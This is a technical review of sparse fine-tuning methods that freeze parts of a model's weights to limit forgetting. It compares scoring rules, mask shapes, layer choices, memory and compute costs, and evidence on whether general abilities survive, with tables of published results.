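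How much damage an open path does depends on how much change travels along it when the model does its old task. Aguilar also froze all of DINOv3's original weights and widened each feed-forward layer by 10% with new, trainable neurons. The new neurons write to the same residual stream that the frozen ones read, yet accuracy was still 0.725 on images and reached 0.868 on the 3D objects. The drift-value mask scored 0.440 on images and 0.882 on the 3D objects. One possible reason is that the added neurons learned to respond mainly to the 3D data and barely activated on photographs.

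### Rows, columns or single weights

The methods also differ in whether they freeze columns (SSU), rows (AWARe) or single entries (Model-Dowser) of a weight matrix. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared all three options when they adapted the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model to Igbo, using Wanda scores and freezing half the weights each time. The original model scored 0.675 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. After training, it scored 0.670 with frozen columns, 0.548 with frozen rows and 0.457 with frozen entries.

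In explaining this result they swap rows and columns, as noted earlier. To see what each shape protects, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

W = [[2, 1], [3, 4]], x = (0.1, 10)

The outputs are 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 10 = 10.2 and 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 10 = 40.3. Suppose training adds 0.5 to every unfrozen weight.

| Frozen weights | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None trained yet | 10.2 | 40.3 |
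| Second column (1 and 4) | 10.25 | 40.35 |
| First row (2 and 1) | 10.2 | 45.35 |

Both outputs change slightly when the second column is frozen. If the first row is frozen instead, the second output rises by 5.05, and the first stays at 10.2 only while the inputs don't change.

The example suggests a better explanation for SSU's result. The second input is 100 times as large as the first, so freezing the weights that multiply it keeps both outputs nearly steady. Freezing a row protects only one output, but later blocks use both. Freezing a column helps when its input is very active on the source data, so freezing the first column here would have done almost nothing to protect the outputs.

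The Wanda score is also better suited to picking columns than rows. In the example, the column totals are 0.5 and 50, a ratio of 100, while the row totals are 10.2 and 40.3. Every row receives the same inputs, so the row totals differ only because the weights do, and most of the information about activity is lost. When entries are scored individually, a weight's size can override its input's activity. A weight of 0.01 on the active input scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 on the quiet input scores 0.2. An entry mask would therefore train the smaller weight first, although changing it by 0.5 would shift the output by 5.

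This account doesn't explain why, as the previous section noted, random columns preserved slightly more than Wanda-chosen rows and clearly more than Wanda-chosen entries, since a random choice ignores activity. Unlike freezing scattered entries, freezing whole columns keeps the layer's response exactly the same for any input carried entirely by the frozen features. That may help even when the columns are random. But without random rows or entries for comparison, the gap could have other causes.

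Aguilar's tests suggest that good single-weight masks are possible. The table shows how much image accuracy DINOv3 retained when attention and different shares of the feed-forward weights were frozen.

| Feed-forward weights frozen | Wanda entries | SSU columns | Drift-value entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.166 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| 35.2% | 0.233 | 0.344 | 0.440 |
| 50% | 0.358 | 0.521 | 0.549 |

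Columns did better than entries when Wanda chose both, but drift-value entries did at least as well as columns at every budget. Drift-value ignores weight size, so this fits the earlier suggestion that columns help by reducing the influence of weight size on the ranking. (In the down matrix, drift-value freezes whole columns anyway.)

AWARe's use of rows is consistent with this, because Liao and colleagues score each row by the activity of the output it computes, which varies between rows. Tan's group chose which weights to train by their Fisher information on the new task, and also got its best results with rows and its worst with columns. The best shape probably depends on the score, and no published comparison tests each shape with a score that suits it.

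### Attention or feed-forward weights

These methods conflict most directly over which part of the block to train. Liao and colleagues train attention and freeze the feed-forward matrices, while Aguilar does the reverse.

| Method | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| AWARe | trains about 70% of query, key and value rows | frozen |
| Aguilar's policy | frozen | trains about 65% of entries |
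| LoKI | frozen | trains 10% to 30% of down-matrix rows in most tests |
| SSU | trains half the columns | trains half the columns |
| Model-Dowser | trains 10% of entries in most tests | trains 10% of entries in most tests |

Liao's group report that when they trained feed-forward blocks, the average score on old tasks fell from about 61 points to below 30, even with their mask in place. They conclude that these blocks hold most of the model's general knowledge. Training the projector was necessary for learning, and freezing it lowered the score on the new task by about 10 points.

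However, their comparison doesn't keep the number of trained weights equal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the three feed-forward matrices of a block hold about 2.7 times as many weights as the query, key and value matrices together. The training settings were also so harsh that full fine-tuning destroyed almost all of the model's abilities. Under those settings, training more weights would cause more forgetting wherever the weights were.

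Aguilar froze attention because it was the largest source of changed inputs in the drift measurement described above. Attention holds only about a quarter of the weights in each block of Qwen3-1.7B, Aguilar's main test model, so it appears to cause more drift per weight than the feed-forward matrices. But Aguilar did not test the opposite policy of training attention with the feed-forward matrices frozen.

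The two findings are therefore compatible. Aguilar's method freezes all of the attention weights and some of the feed-forward weights, while AWARe freezes all of the feed-forward weights and some of the attention weights. Both preserve more of the model's old abilities than training every weight. Training either part can also be enough for learning. Aguilar's models learned about 99% of the invented facts without changing attention, and AWARe reached 86.9% on questions about diagrams without changing the feed-forward matrices. The tasks differ too much to show which part is better to train in general.

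*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) also trains feed-forward weights, but far fewer of them. It builds on research that treats feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which the up matrix detects patterns and the down matrix holds the information to retrieve. The method looks for parts of the down matrix that contribute little to existing abilities and trains only those.

To score each part, they run questions from the MMLU exam through the model. They scale an output feature from zero to its actual value in seven steps and average the gradient of the model's answer score along the way. In each layer, they then choose the rows that most often have the lowest scores. (In the memory account, the stored items correspond to columns of the down matrix, each being what one hidden feature adds to the residual stream. LoKI scores and trains rows, so its link to that research is looser than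 the paper suggests.)

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoKI to call software functions lowered its scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 1.2%. LoKI trained 30% of the down-matrix rows, about 7% of the model's weights. The average drop was 16.1% with LoRA and 4.9% with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Accuracy at calling functions was almost the same, at 58.9% for LoKI and DoRA and 58.3% for LoRA. In a second test, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to rank search results, full fine-tuning lowered the general benchmark scores by 84.1% and LoKI lowered them by 0.5%. LoKI also ranked results slightly better.

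It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from the score. Wang and colleagues did not test training a random selection of rows, so most of the benefit could come from confining training to a small part of the down matrix. The low-scoring rows also contribute to performance. Setting the lowest-scoring 1% to zero lowered benchmark performance by 11.4%, compared with 36.7% for the highest-scoring 1%.

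Training only the down matrix may also be too restrictive for some targets. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested S2FT, which trains a few channels, on their Igbo task. When it trained only down matrices, English performance fell by 3.3% and Igbo improved by just 2.3%. With eight times the budget, English fell by 8.2% and Igbo improved by 15.0%, while with SSU English fell by 4.0% and Igbo improved by 30.7%. Learning a new language probably requires wider changes than learning a format for function calls.

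Another run trained part of the attention output matrix along with the down matrix. English performance fell by as much as 23.1%, and arithmetic accuracy by 61.6%. This fits Aguilar's finding that attention spreads disturbance, but some of the Igbo scores fell too, so the run may simply have been unstable.

### How deep to train, and how to share the mask between layers

Training only the last blocks of a transformer isolates the earlier ones. Nothing before the first trainable block changes, so the earlier blocks receive the same inputs and compute the same outputs as before. Extending training towards the input removes this protection and lets changes pass through more blocks.

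Hwang and colleagues found that forgetting got worse as they trained earlier layers. They point out that researchers had mostly tested earlier methods for image-and-text models on shallow fine-tuning, with SPIDER training at most the last five layers of LLaVA and ModelTailor the last 12. On ImageNet-R, training all 28 of NVILA's layers instead of the last 20 lowered the H-score by about 11 points with full fine-tuning, but by only about 1.5 with Model-Dowser. These results show that a mask that freezes 90% of each layer can make deep fine-tuning much safer, but they don't isolate the effect of depth, because training more layers also means training more weights.

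Methods also differ in whether they rank all layers in one list or give each layer an equal share of the mask. Model-Dowser, LoKI and Aguilar's policy divide the mask evenly, while AWARe uses one list. Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches at several frozen fractions. Retention below is the percentage of the original accuracy kept after training on the IconQA diagram questions.

| Rows frozen | Retention, one list | Retention, equal shares | IconQA, one list | IconQA, equal shares |
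|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6 | 95.7 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| 30% | 98.4 | 96.5 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| 50% | 99.1 | 97.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| 70% | 99.0 | 98.7 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| 90% | 99.8 | 98.7 | 54.6 | 84.1 |

Ranking the weights of all layers in one list worked slightly better when 30% were frozen, the default, but the model learned far less at 90%. The way AWARe scales its scores may contribute to this. Within a layer, the squared scores for one example always add up to 1. If a layer has four equally active features, each scores 0.5. If one of the four has nearly all the activity, it scores close to 1 and the others score close to 0. A single cutoff of 0.4 would freeze all of the first layer but only a quarter of the second. When a high fraction of weights is frozen, using one list could therefore leave some layers almost no room to learn.

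LoKI caused much less forgetting when it trained an equal share of rows in each layer. Wang and colleagues trained 10% of the down-matrix rows in the search-ranking test. General performance fell by 8.9% with equal shares, but by 30.5% when they trained the lowest-scoring rows from a single list covering all layers, and by 39.0% when they trained the highest-scoring ones. The highest- and lowest-scoring rows tend to sit in the same layers, so both of these choices concentrated the training in a few layers. Spreading the changes out seems to have mattered more here than avoiding the important rows.

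Both studies support giving each layer an equal share of the trainable weights when training only a small part of the network. With 70% of the rows trainable, as in AWARe's default, the split matters much less because even an uneven mask leaves most layers able to adapt.

### Masks that go out of date

A static mask can also go out of date as training changes the model. Aguilar recomputed the scores for two language models after 40 passes through the invented facts. The published overlaps imply that the new drift-value masks still contained about 85% to 86% of the weights in the original masks, while the new Fisher information masks contained 64% to 71%. Two unrelated masks of this size would share about 35% of their weights.

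Fisher masks are less stable than drift-value masks even without training. When Aguilar computed Fisher masks from two different samples of calibration text, the masks shared about 82% of their weights, compared with 94% for drift-value. Some of the change in the Fisher mask during training may therefore come from noisy estimates rather than real changes in importance.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B with static masks, drift-value's lead over Fisher in retention grew from 0.002 after 40 passes to 0.010 after 80 and 0.043 after 160. Only the last difference was clear, and the model had learned 99.7% of the facts with either mask. Aguilar found no clear difference after 160 passes on the other three models, so this is weak evidence that drift-value generally retains more after long training.

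Recomputing the Fisher mask every 20 passes raised its retention on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.400 to 0.441, close to the 0.443 of a static drift-value mask. An outdated mask therefore seems to explain Fisher's disadvantage on this model. It doesn't explain all the forgetting, because retention with the static drift-value mask still fell from about 0.52 after 40 passes to 0.443 at the end, and recomputing that mask every 40 passes improved the final result by only 0.003. The weights outside the mask kept changing, which kept altering the inputs to the frozen ones.

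Dynamic masks have a different risk: over a long run, they may let training change almost any weight. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained with GMT kept losing English ability, however large a share of updates they blocked. But GMT also uses target data to choose its updates. Aguilar's recomputed Fisher masks used general English text and did not increase forgetting, which suggests that the choice of data was at least part of GMT's problem.

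## What does each score cost in memory and compute?

Sparse fine-tuning uses memory and compute once to calculate the scores, then again at every training step. The amount needed for scoring depends mostly on which score is used. The amount needed for each training step depends mainly on how many weights the mask leaves trainable, how those weights are arranged, and whether the mask changes during training.

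### Computing the scores

A convenient unit of compute is the arithmetic in one forward pass. A backward pass takes about two units because it computes two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units per example.

Magnitude scores need no passes through the model. Wanda scores need one forward pass per calibration example, and Ilin and colleagues use 128 samples from C4, a large collection of web text. A program can add up the squares of each input feature as the model runs and discard the activations. Llama-2-7B has about 1.1 million input features across its weight matrices, so the totals fit in 5 MB.

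Existing code can need much more memory. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, ran out of GPU memory when they tried Wanda's official code. They explain that during pruning, the program prunes each layer right after scoring it, so the model shrinks as the program runs. During fine-tuning, the model stays at full size, and any stored activations take additional memory.

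Fisher information needs a separate backward pass for each example, because a single pass over a batch would average the gradients before squaring them. Aguilar computed one gradient for each of 12 short prompts, which takes about 36 units, compared with 12 for drift-value on the same prompts. Memory is the bigger problem, because Fisher information needs a running total for every weight, which takes 28 GB for seven billion weights at 32 bits each. Li and Bhaskara say that gradient-based scores need as much memory as full fine-tuning, and they instead used weight magnitude in their main language-model tests.

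They also propose estimating the gradient-times-weight score from forward passes alone. The method moves all the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient from the difference in loss. This takes no more memory than running the model, but each estimate is so noisy that they average 2,048 of them, which takes 4,096 forward passes. Even then, they expect to miss more than a fifth of the neurons that truly belong in the top 10%.

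Model-Dowser's Jacobian score uses 64 prompts with 8 lists of random signs each, which takes 512 backward passes. Hwang and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but their main experiments train on 10,000 examples for five epochs, so scoring adds about 1% to the number of backward passes. Far fewer passes might be enough, since scores from eight passes (four prompts with two lists each) had a rank correlation of 0.861 with scores from real questions, compared with 0.891 for all 512.

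The table compares the scores. The storage figures are calculated for Llama-2-7B with 32-bit numbers.

| Score | Data | Passes | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | none | none | none |
| Wanda | 128 text samples | 128 forward | about 5 MB |
| AWARe | examples of source tasks | one forward per example | under 10 MB |
| Drift-value | 12 short prompts | 12 forward | under 10 MB |
| Fisher | 12 short prompts | 12 forward, 12 backward | about 26 GB |
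| Gradient × weight, estimated | target examples | 4,096 forward | under 10 MB |
| Jacobian score | 64 prompts from the model | up to 512 forward, 512 backward | 0.6 GB or more |

The Jacobian score can use less storage than Fisher information because each prompt contributes one sensitivity per output feature and one activation per input feature. A program can store these values for all 64 prompts and compute their products one weight matrix at a time. If it instead keeps a running total for every weight, it needs about as much storage as Fisher information.

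None of these scores takes much computing time compared with training. Yamaguchi's group, for example, ran at most about a million tokens through the model to compute Wanda scores and then trained it on 200 million, so scoring took less than 0.2% of the arithmetic. A developer has to compute a score based on source data only once per model, but must recompute scores based on target gradients for every task.

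### Memory for a model with seven billion weights

At 16 bits each, seven billion weights take 14 GB, and their gradients take another 14 GB. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, usually at 32 bits, which adds 56 GB. The total is 84 GB, excluding activations.

The simplest way to apply a mask is to multiply the gradients by it, but this saves no optimiser memory because Adam still stores two numbers for every frozen weight, even though they stay at zero. The mask itself adds 0.9 GB at one bit per weight, or 7 GB at one byte per weight, which is what PyTorch uses for true-or-false values.

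To save memory, the program has to store Adam's averages only for the weights it trains. If it trains a tenth of the weights, these averages take 5.6 GB, and a list of the weights' positions takes another 2.8 GB at 32 bits per position. The program can also compute the gradients for one matrix at a time, keep those it needs and discard the rest immediately. The table compares both approaches with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 64, which has about 160 million trainable weights in Llama-2-7B.

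| Memory in GB | Full fine-tuning | Gradients multiplied by a mask | Compact storage, 10% trained | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14.3 |
| Gradients | 14 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Adam's averages | 56 | 56 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Mask or positions | – | 0.9 | 2.8 | – |
| Total before activations | 84 | 84.9 | 23.8 | 15.9 |

Each position in a list takes 32 bits, while a mask takes one bit for every weight in the model, so the list is smaller only when training less than about 3% of the weights. At 10%, a mask would save 1.9 GB over the list, but the program would have to compute the positions from the mask at every weight update.

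Hwang and colleagues compare Model-Dowser, which they say needs no more memory than standard fine-tuning, with methods that need more. Training a tenth of the weights doesn't by itself reduce the memory needed.

### Why activations and arithmetic barely change

Consider the backward pass through one layer, Y = WX. It computes two products:

- gradient for the inputs = Wᵀ × (gradient for Y)
- gradient for the weights = (gradient for Y) × Xᵀ

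Earlier layers need the gradient for the inputs, and computing it uses every weight in W, frozen or not. A mask can reduce only the work of computing the weight gradient, which is about a third of a training step's arithmetic. Even if a program skipped all of that work for the frozen weights, training a tenth of the weights would still take 70% of the usual arithmetic. In practice the mask saves even less, because GPUs are built to multiply full matrices, and it is usually faster to compute the whole product and discard most of it. Ilin's group point out that both scattered masks and LoRA still require forward and backward passes through the frozen model.

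The second product also needs the layer's inputs, so the program has to keep X from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. If a random mask left 10% of the weights trainable, a column of 4,096 weights would have about 410 trainable ones. Nearly every column would therefore need its input feature kept in memory. Freezing entire columns would remove the need to store their inputs. Training only the last layers also saves memory and arithmetic, since the backward pass can stop at the first trainable layer.

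Li and Bhaskara's measurements show that much of the memory used in training does not depend on the number of trained weights. They compared LoRA with VeRA, a variant that shares its matrices between layers and so trains only 1.4 million weights in Llama-2-7B instead of 160 million. Excluding the model itself, training took 23.46 GB with LoRA and 22.97 GB with VeRA, about half a gigabyte less.

### Masks that change during training

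Hwang's group put SPIDER's memory at three times the number of trainable parameters, compared with one times for a static mask. They attribute the difference to two extra tables with a number for every weight, one for the gradients accumulated during training and one for the fractions that scale each update. SPIDER also pulls weights back towards their pretrained values, which would seem to require a copy of those values too.

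In the seven-billion-weight example, two extra tables at 32 bits would add 56 GB to the 84 GB for full fine-tuning, so total memory would rise by two thirds rather than triple. The extra memory can still limit how many layers can be trained. Even after moving SPIDER from GPUs with 40 GB of memory to GPUs with 143 GB, Hwang and colleagues could use it to train at most the last 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. They trained all 32 with Model-Dowser.

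A dynamic mask can also use less memory than full fine-tuning if it doesn't depend on a history of gradients. NanoAdam, which selects weights by size alone, is one example. Zhou and colleagues calculate the optimiser memory for Llama-2-7B with 1% of the weights trained at a time:

| Optimiser | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|
| AdamW, 16-bit averages | 25.1 |
| AdamW, 8-bit averages | 12.55 |
| MicroAdam | 5.65 |
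| NanoAdam | 0.38 |

AdamW takes less memory here than the 56 GB calculated above because Zhou's group assume 16-bit averages and slightly fewer weights. NanoAdam's figure also assumes 16-bit positions. With ordinary 64-bit positions, it would double to 0.75 GB. At 10% of the weights, where most of their language experiments start, it would be about 3.8 GB even with 16-bit positions.

The saving in total memory is smaller. Training OPT-1.3B with NanoAdam took an average of 11.60 GB per GPU, 36% less than the 18.16 GB with AdamW. The reduction was 9% for BERT-base, where the optimiser accounts for less of the total.

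NanoAdam was also slower than AdamW, although Zhou and colleagues describe the two running times as comparable. They measured an average of 69 minutes per task for NanoAdam on OPT-1.3B, compared with 50 for AdamW. On BERT-base, NanoAdam took 34 minutes and AdamW took 15. Reselecting the weights and gathering scattered values from memory probably account for much of the difference. NanoAdam was still much faster than GaLore, another memory-saving optimiser, which took 165 minutes on OPT-1.3B.

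### Turning scattered weights into blocks

If the trainable weights form complete rows or columns, a program can treat them as a small, full matrix. It then needs one position per row instead of one per weight, and ordinary GPU routines can do the arithmetic. Li and Bhaskara's method, SPruFT, trains a fixed number of rows in each weight matrix. It calculates the layer's output as

Y = WX + M(ΔW · X)

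where W is frozen, ΔW holds the changes to the chosen rows, and M puts the results in the right places. With 128 rows and 4,096 input features, ΔW has about 524,000 entries but only 128 positions to store.

The program multiplies W and the changes by X separately, so it computes gradients only for the chosen rows. If it added the changes to W first and then multiplied by X, it would compute a gradient for the whole matrix.

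The experiment compared SPruFT with LoRA and with RoSA, which combines LoRA with a scattered sparse mask. Each method trained between 2.0% and 2.4% of the model's weights. The memory figures exclude the model itself, and accuracy is the average over eight sets of commonsense questions.

| Method | Llama-2-7B memory (GB) | Accuracy | Llama-3-8B memory (GB) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPruFT | 17.62 | 74.53 | 24.49 | 80.55 |
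| LoRA | 23.46 | 74.23 | 30.37 | 76.50 |
| RoSA | 44.69 | 72.20 | 48.40 | 78.80 |

SPruFT used 25% less memory than LoRA on Llama-2-7B, not counting the model's own weights. Counting them, at the 32 bits each used in this test, reduces the saving to about 12%. Part of the saving comes from LoRA's use of dropout, which randomly zeroes part of each layer's input during training and so requires storing another set of values. Without dropout, LoRA's memory use would probably be closer to SPruFT's. RoSA's result may also be partly due to its software, since its developers wrote their own implementation while LoRA has a widely used standard one.

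Memory use also depends on which matrices contain the trainable rows. When Li and Bhaskara froze the query, key and value matrices and trained 128 rows in each of the others, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B took 15.58 GB. Training 64 rows in every matrix took 16.20 GB, even though it trained fewer weights in total (73 million compared with 95 million), because training more matrices requires storing more of their inputs.

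According to Ilin and colleagues, S2FT gets dense blocks by choosing a few attention heads and feed-forward channels, then reordering the matrices so that the chosen weights sit together. Reordering doesn't change the model's behaviour if the rows of the gate and up matrices and the columns of the down matrix all move in the same order, because each hidden feature still connects to the same weights. SMT (sparse matrix tuning) instead trains selected blocks within each matrix.

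These savings depend on training few weights. SPruFT trains about 2% of the model, choosing the rows with the largest weights to help it learn the new task. A version meant to limit forgetting could train low-scoring rows instead and save just as much. But a mask like AWARe's, which trains 70% of the rows in the matrices it covers, would save much less. Choosing between rows and columns also affects how much the model forgets, so the option that saves the most memory and compute may cause more forgetting.

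### Training without a backward pass

A very small static mask makes larger memory savings possible. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs with Transferable Static Sparsity* (Guo, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes SensZOQ, which fine-tunes Llama-2-7B in less than 8 GB of GPU memory. SensZOQ trains 0.1% of the weights, stores the others at 4 bits each, and never computes a gradient during training.

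Each step draws a random number z for every trainable weight and runs the model twice, once with each weight moved by +εz and once by −εz, where ε is a small constant. The difference in loss shows whether that combination of changes helps:

estimated gradient = z × [loss(w + εz) − loss(w − εz)] / 2ε

If ε is 0.01 and the two losses are 2.03 and 2.01, the fraction is 1.0, so the update subtracts from each weight its own z times the learning rate. The method has no backward pass, so it doesn't need to store activations for one, and it doesn't use Adam's averages. Most of the remaining memory holds the model, which takes about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

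This requires a static mask. With a dynamic mask, any weight might need training later, so the program would have to keep converting weights between 4-bit and 16-bit form. Guo and colleagues choose the weights with the highest empirical Fisher information on C4 text. They make this selection in advance on a large computer, so a phone or laptop only has to do the training. They use the same mask for every task, and it did nearly as well as masks computed from each task's own gradients.

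The average accuracies on eight language tasks for Llama-2-7B were:

| Method | Frozen weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.9 |
| LoRA, gradient-free | 4-bit | 71.2 |
| All weights, gradient-free | – | 73.1 |
| SensZOQ | 4-bit | 75.3 |
| All weights, Adam | – | 82.3 |

SensZOQ scored higher than the other gradient-free methods but seven points lower than ordinary training with Adam. It can still be the better choice when memory is the limit. OPT-6.7B averaged 73.3 when trained with SensZOQ, while the much smaller OPT-1.3B averaged 72.3 when fully trained with Adam. On one task, the larger model needed 5.6 GB of memory and the smaller one 12.5 GB. Gradient-free training also learns slowly, because each step tests only one random direction, and Guo's group plot runs of 20,000 steps.

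This approach would be hard to combine with a protective mask. The signal in each step is the difference between two losses. Its expected square is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients of the trainable weights. Guo and colleagues found that between 0.1% and 1% of the weights account for about half of that sum, which is why training so few can work. A mask that protects old abilities would freeze many of these weights and make the signal much weaker. The accuracies above measure only how well the models learned the new tasks.

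### When LoRA is cheaper

LoRA uses less memory than a scattered mask that trains 10% or more of the weights, even if the mask uses compact storage. In the seven-billion-weight example, gradients, Adam's averages and positions take 9.8 GB for the 10% mask, while LoRA's extra weights, gradients and averages take 1.9 GB. LoRA also skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which removes close to a third of the arithmetic, and its frozen weights can be stored at 4 bits. If both methods train about 2% of the model, which one uses less memory depends on the mask's shape. SPruFT, which trains whole rows, used less memory than LoRA, but RoSA, with its scattered mask, used much more.

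LoRA's files are smaller too. At rank 8, LoRA trains 21 million weights in Llama-3-8B, which take 42 MB at 16 bits. A scattered mask with the same number of weights needs another 84 MB to store their positions. However, a developer can recover a magnitude mask from the original weights, and can use one copy of a source-based mask for all tasks. Files for protective masks are much larger. If a method like SSU changes half the weights of a seven-billion-weight model, the new values alone take about 7 GB per task.

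The benefit of the extra memory is less certain. With ordinary 16-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.053 higher on retention with Aguilar's drift-value mask than with LoRA, and it learned the invented facts about equally well with both. But when Aguilar used random rounding for the drift-value run, its retention score was 0.047 lower than that of the same LoRA run.

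## Does what survives amount to pretrained generalisation?

Papers on sparse fine-tuning often say that a mask preserves a model's general abilities or pretrained knowledge. This could mean three things. The narrowest is that the model keeps its scores on a few old benchmarks. A broader claim is that it also keeps abilities that weren't used to choose the mask. The broadest is that it can still handle new kinds of input, which is much of the point of pretraining on varied data. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but it doesn't establish the other two, because a mask computed on examples of a task might protect little besides that task.

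### Tasks the model had practised

Many of the results for image-and-text models support only the narrow claim. Liao and colleagues measured what AWARe preserved in LLaVA-1.5-7B with four sets of questions about images (OKVQA, OCRVQA, GQA and TextVQA), and they report that LLaVA had already been trained on all four. The model kept 98.4% of its accuracy on them, so it still does well at tasks it was trained on. That matters to anyone who uses it for those tasks, but the model could have lost many other abilities without changing this figure.

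Their tests on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B are more varied, with questions about visual illusions, microscope images, scanned documents, small details in photographs and science diagrams. After the model was trained on medical questions with AWARe, its scores on the five benchmarks were 96% to 105% of the originals. After training on driving, they were 92% to 99%. Liao's group doesn't describe these benchmarks as part of Qwen's training, though public question sets often end up in training data. The group also doesn't state which calibration data it used for this model.

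The comparison with full fine-tuning probably exaggerates how much knowledge AWARe preserved. After the medical training, the fully fine-tuned model scored 4% on the science diagrams, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It must often have answered in a form that the test didn't accept, so part of what AWARe preserved was the tendency to answer in an accepted form.

### Abilities the score didn't target

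One way to test the second claim is to compute the mask on one task and measure retention on others. Liao's group did this with the same four question sets, using one at a time as calibration data before training LLaVA on the IconQA diagram questions. Averaged across their results, accuracy was 59.1 on the task that supplied the calibration data and 58.3 on the others, compared with 61.1 for the original model and 49.9 with a random mask. Most of the protection therefore carried over to tasks that weren't used to compute the score.

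Variety in the calibration data also seems to matter more than a close match to the test task. A mask computed on all four tasks scored 57.7 on TextVQA, compared with 56.1 for one computed on TextVQA alone. Calibrating on MMMU instead also made little difference after caption training, with retention at 93.9% rather than 94.2%. But all four tests ask short questions about pictures, and LLaVA had already been trained on them all, so the protection only had to generalise to similar, familiar tasks.

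Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a more distant ability by running their adapted language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They also ran a set of safety tests in English. The table shows the average loss relative to the original model. Several figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Coding, 7B | Coding, 13B | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
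| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% | 42% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random columns frozen | 26% | 12% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| AdaLoRA | 16% | 11% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| SSU | 10.4% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The original 7-billion-weight model solved 73 of the programming problems. After training, it solved about 65 on average with SSU and 37 with full fine-tuning. The safety results are less informative for the smaller model, since even full fine-tuning lowered its score by only 6.3%.

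Yamaguchi's group interprets the coding result as a sign that SSU protects "universal functional units" for abilities like logic, rather than surface features of English. The result is good evidence that SSU's benefit extends beyond chat, but the benefit may not extend to abilities missing from the calibration data. The 500 calibration examples came from a general instruction-tuning set, and such sets usually include programming questions and examples of refusing harmful requests. A cleaner test would be to remove all code from the calibration data and see whether coding ability still survived.

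The closest experiment to that test used Alpaca, the public instruction set, as calibration data. Retraining the smaller model on Igbo with the resulting mask gave a safety score of 0.849, against 0.851 with the original calibration data, and no result differed by more than one point. Cutting the calibration sample from 500 examples to 128 changed no result by more than 1.2 points. The Alpaca comparison didn't include coding. The safety tests were in English, and the researchers warn that standard benchmarks could miss safety problems in the adapted languages.

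A small average drop in performance can hide a large drop in one ability. With Olmo 3, SSU lowered performance on English tasks by only 1.1% on average, but it lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 85.3% to 77.7%. Full fine-tuning lowered arithmetic accuracy to 66.6%.

Aguilar checked one ability outside the three tests that define retention in the experiments with invented facts. On 200 MMLU questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.031 higher with the drift-value mask than with a random one. The effect is small and only just passes Aguilar's threshold for a real difference. MMLU is a fair test of an ability the mask did not target, because the calibration data was 12 short English prompts.

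Most results from larger models support only the narrow claim. Aguilar's gains over a random mask held up on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but these models were tested on the same three benchmarks. The coding and safety results for the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 are the best evidence at that size that other abilities survive too.

### New kinds of input

The third claim needs tests that differ from both the calibration data and the fine-tuning data. Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, came at this from the fine-tuning side. GaLLoP gives each weight the score

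s = |g| / (|w| + ε)

where g is the weight's average gradient on the target data, w is its pretrained value, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It ranks all the weights in one list and trains the highest-scoring ones. A large gradient is meant to pick out weights that help with the new task, and a small magnitude to spare the pretrained knowledge. This is almost the same ratio that GEM uses, without GEM's way of sharing the budget between layers. It needs no source data.

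They trained a model on one of eight sets of commonsense and science questions, then tested it on that set and the other seven. They repeated this with each set as the training data. They trained between 0.24% and 1.85% of the weights in Llama 3 8B, and between 0.37% and 2.86% in Gemma 2B.

With Llama 3 8B, GaLLoP had the best combination of average scores on the set it was trained on and the other seven at every budget. It led SAFT, which chooses weights by gradient size alone, by roughly 10 points on both measures, though the lead shrank at the largest budget. SpIEL, which keeps changing its selection during training, learned its training set well but scored roughly 30 or more points lower on the others, and full fine-tuning failed on both.

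GaLLoP differs from SAFT mainly in dividing the gradient by the weight's size, so its advantage over SAFT suggests that favouring small weights helps a model outside its training set. But in the captioning test described earlier, choosing weights by their target gradients preserved less than choosing them at random. GaLLoP's advantage could come from undoing some of that harm, and the comparison has no random-mask baseline to show whether it does more.

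Choudhary and colleagues measure forgetting with a forget ratio:

forget ratio = max(0, (A₀ − A₁) / A₀)

A₀ is the original model's average accuracy on the seven other sets, and A₁ is the average after training. GaLLoP's forget ratio was zero at every budget, but a model can have a ratio of zero and still have forgotten something. Suppose a model starts at 40% on all seven sets and ends at 70% on five and 10% on two. Its average rises to about 53%, so the ratio is zero, although it has lost three quarters of its accuracy on two sets. A second measure is the number of sets on which accuracy falls to about zero. This number was zero for every model trained with GaLLoP or SAFT, but it would also be zero for the model in this example.

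The Gemma results are even less informative about forgetting, because the original model scored close to zero on these tests and had almost no accuracy to lose. Training its smallest weights raised accuracy to about 50–70% on the trained set and 30–40% on the others, while training its largest weights left both at 3–4%. Choudhary's group concludes that training small weights enhances pretrained knowledge. A simpler reading is that the model learned how to answer such questions, which allowed it to use its existing knowledge. On Gemma, LoRA and its variant DoRA also did better on average than GaLLoP at the two smallest budgets.

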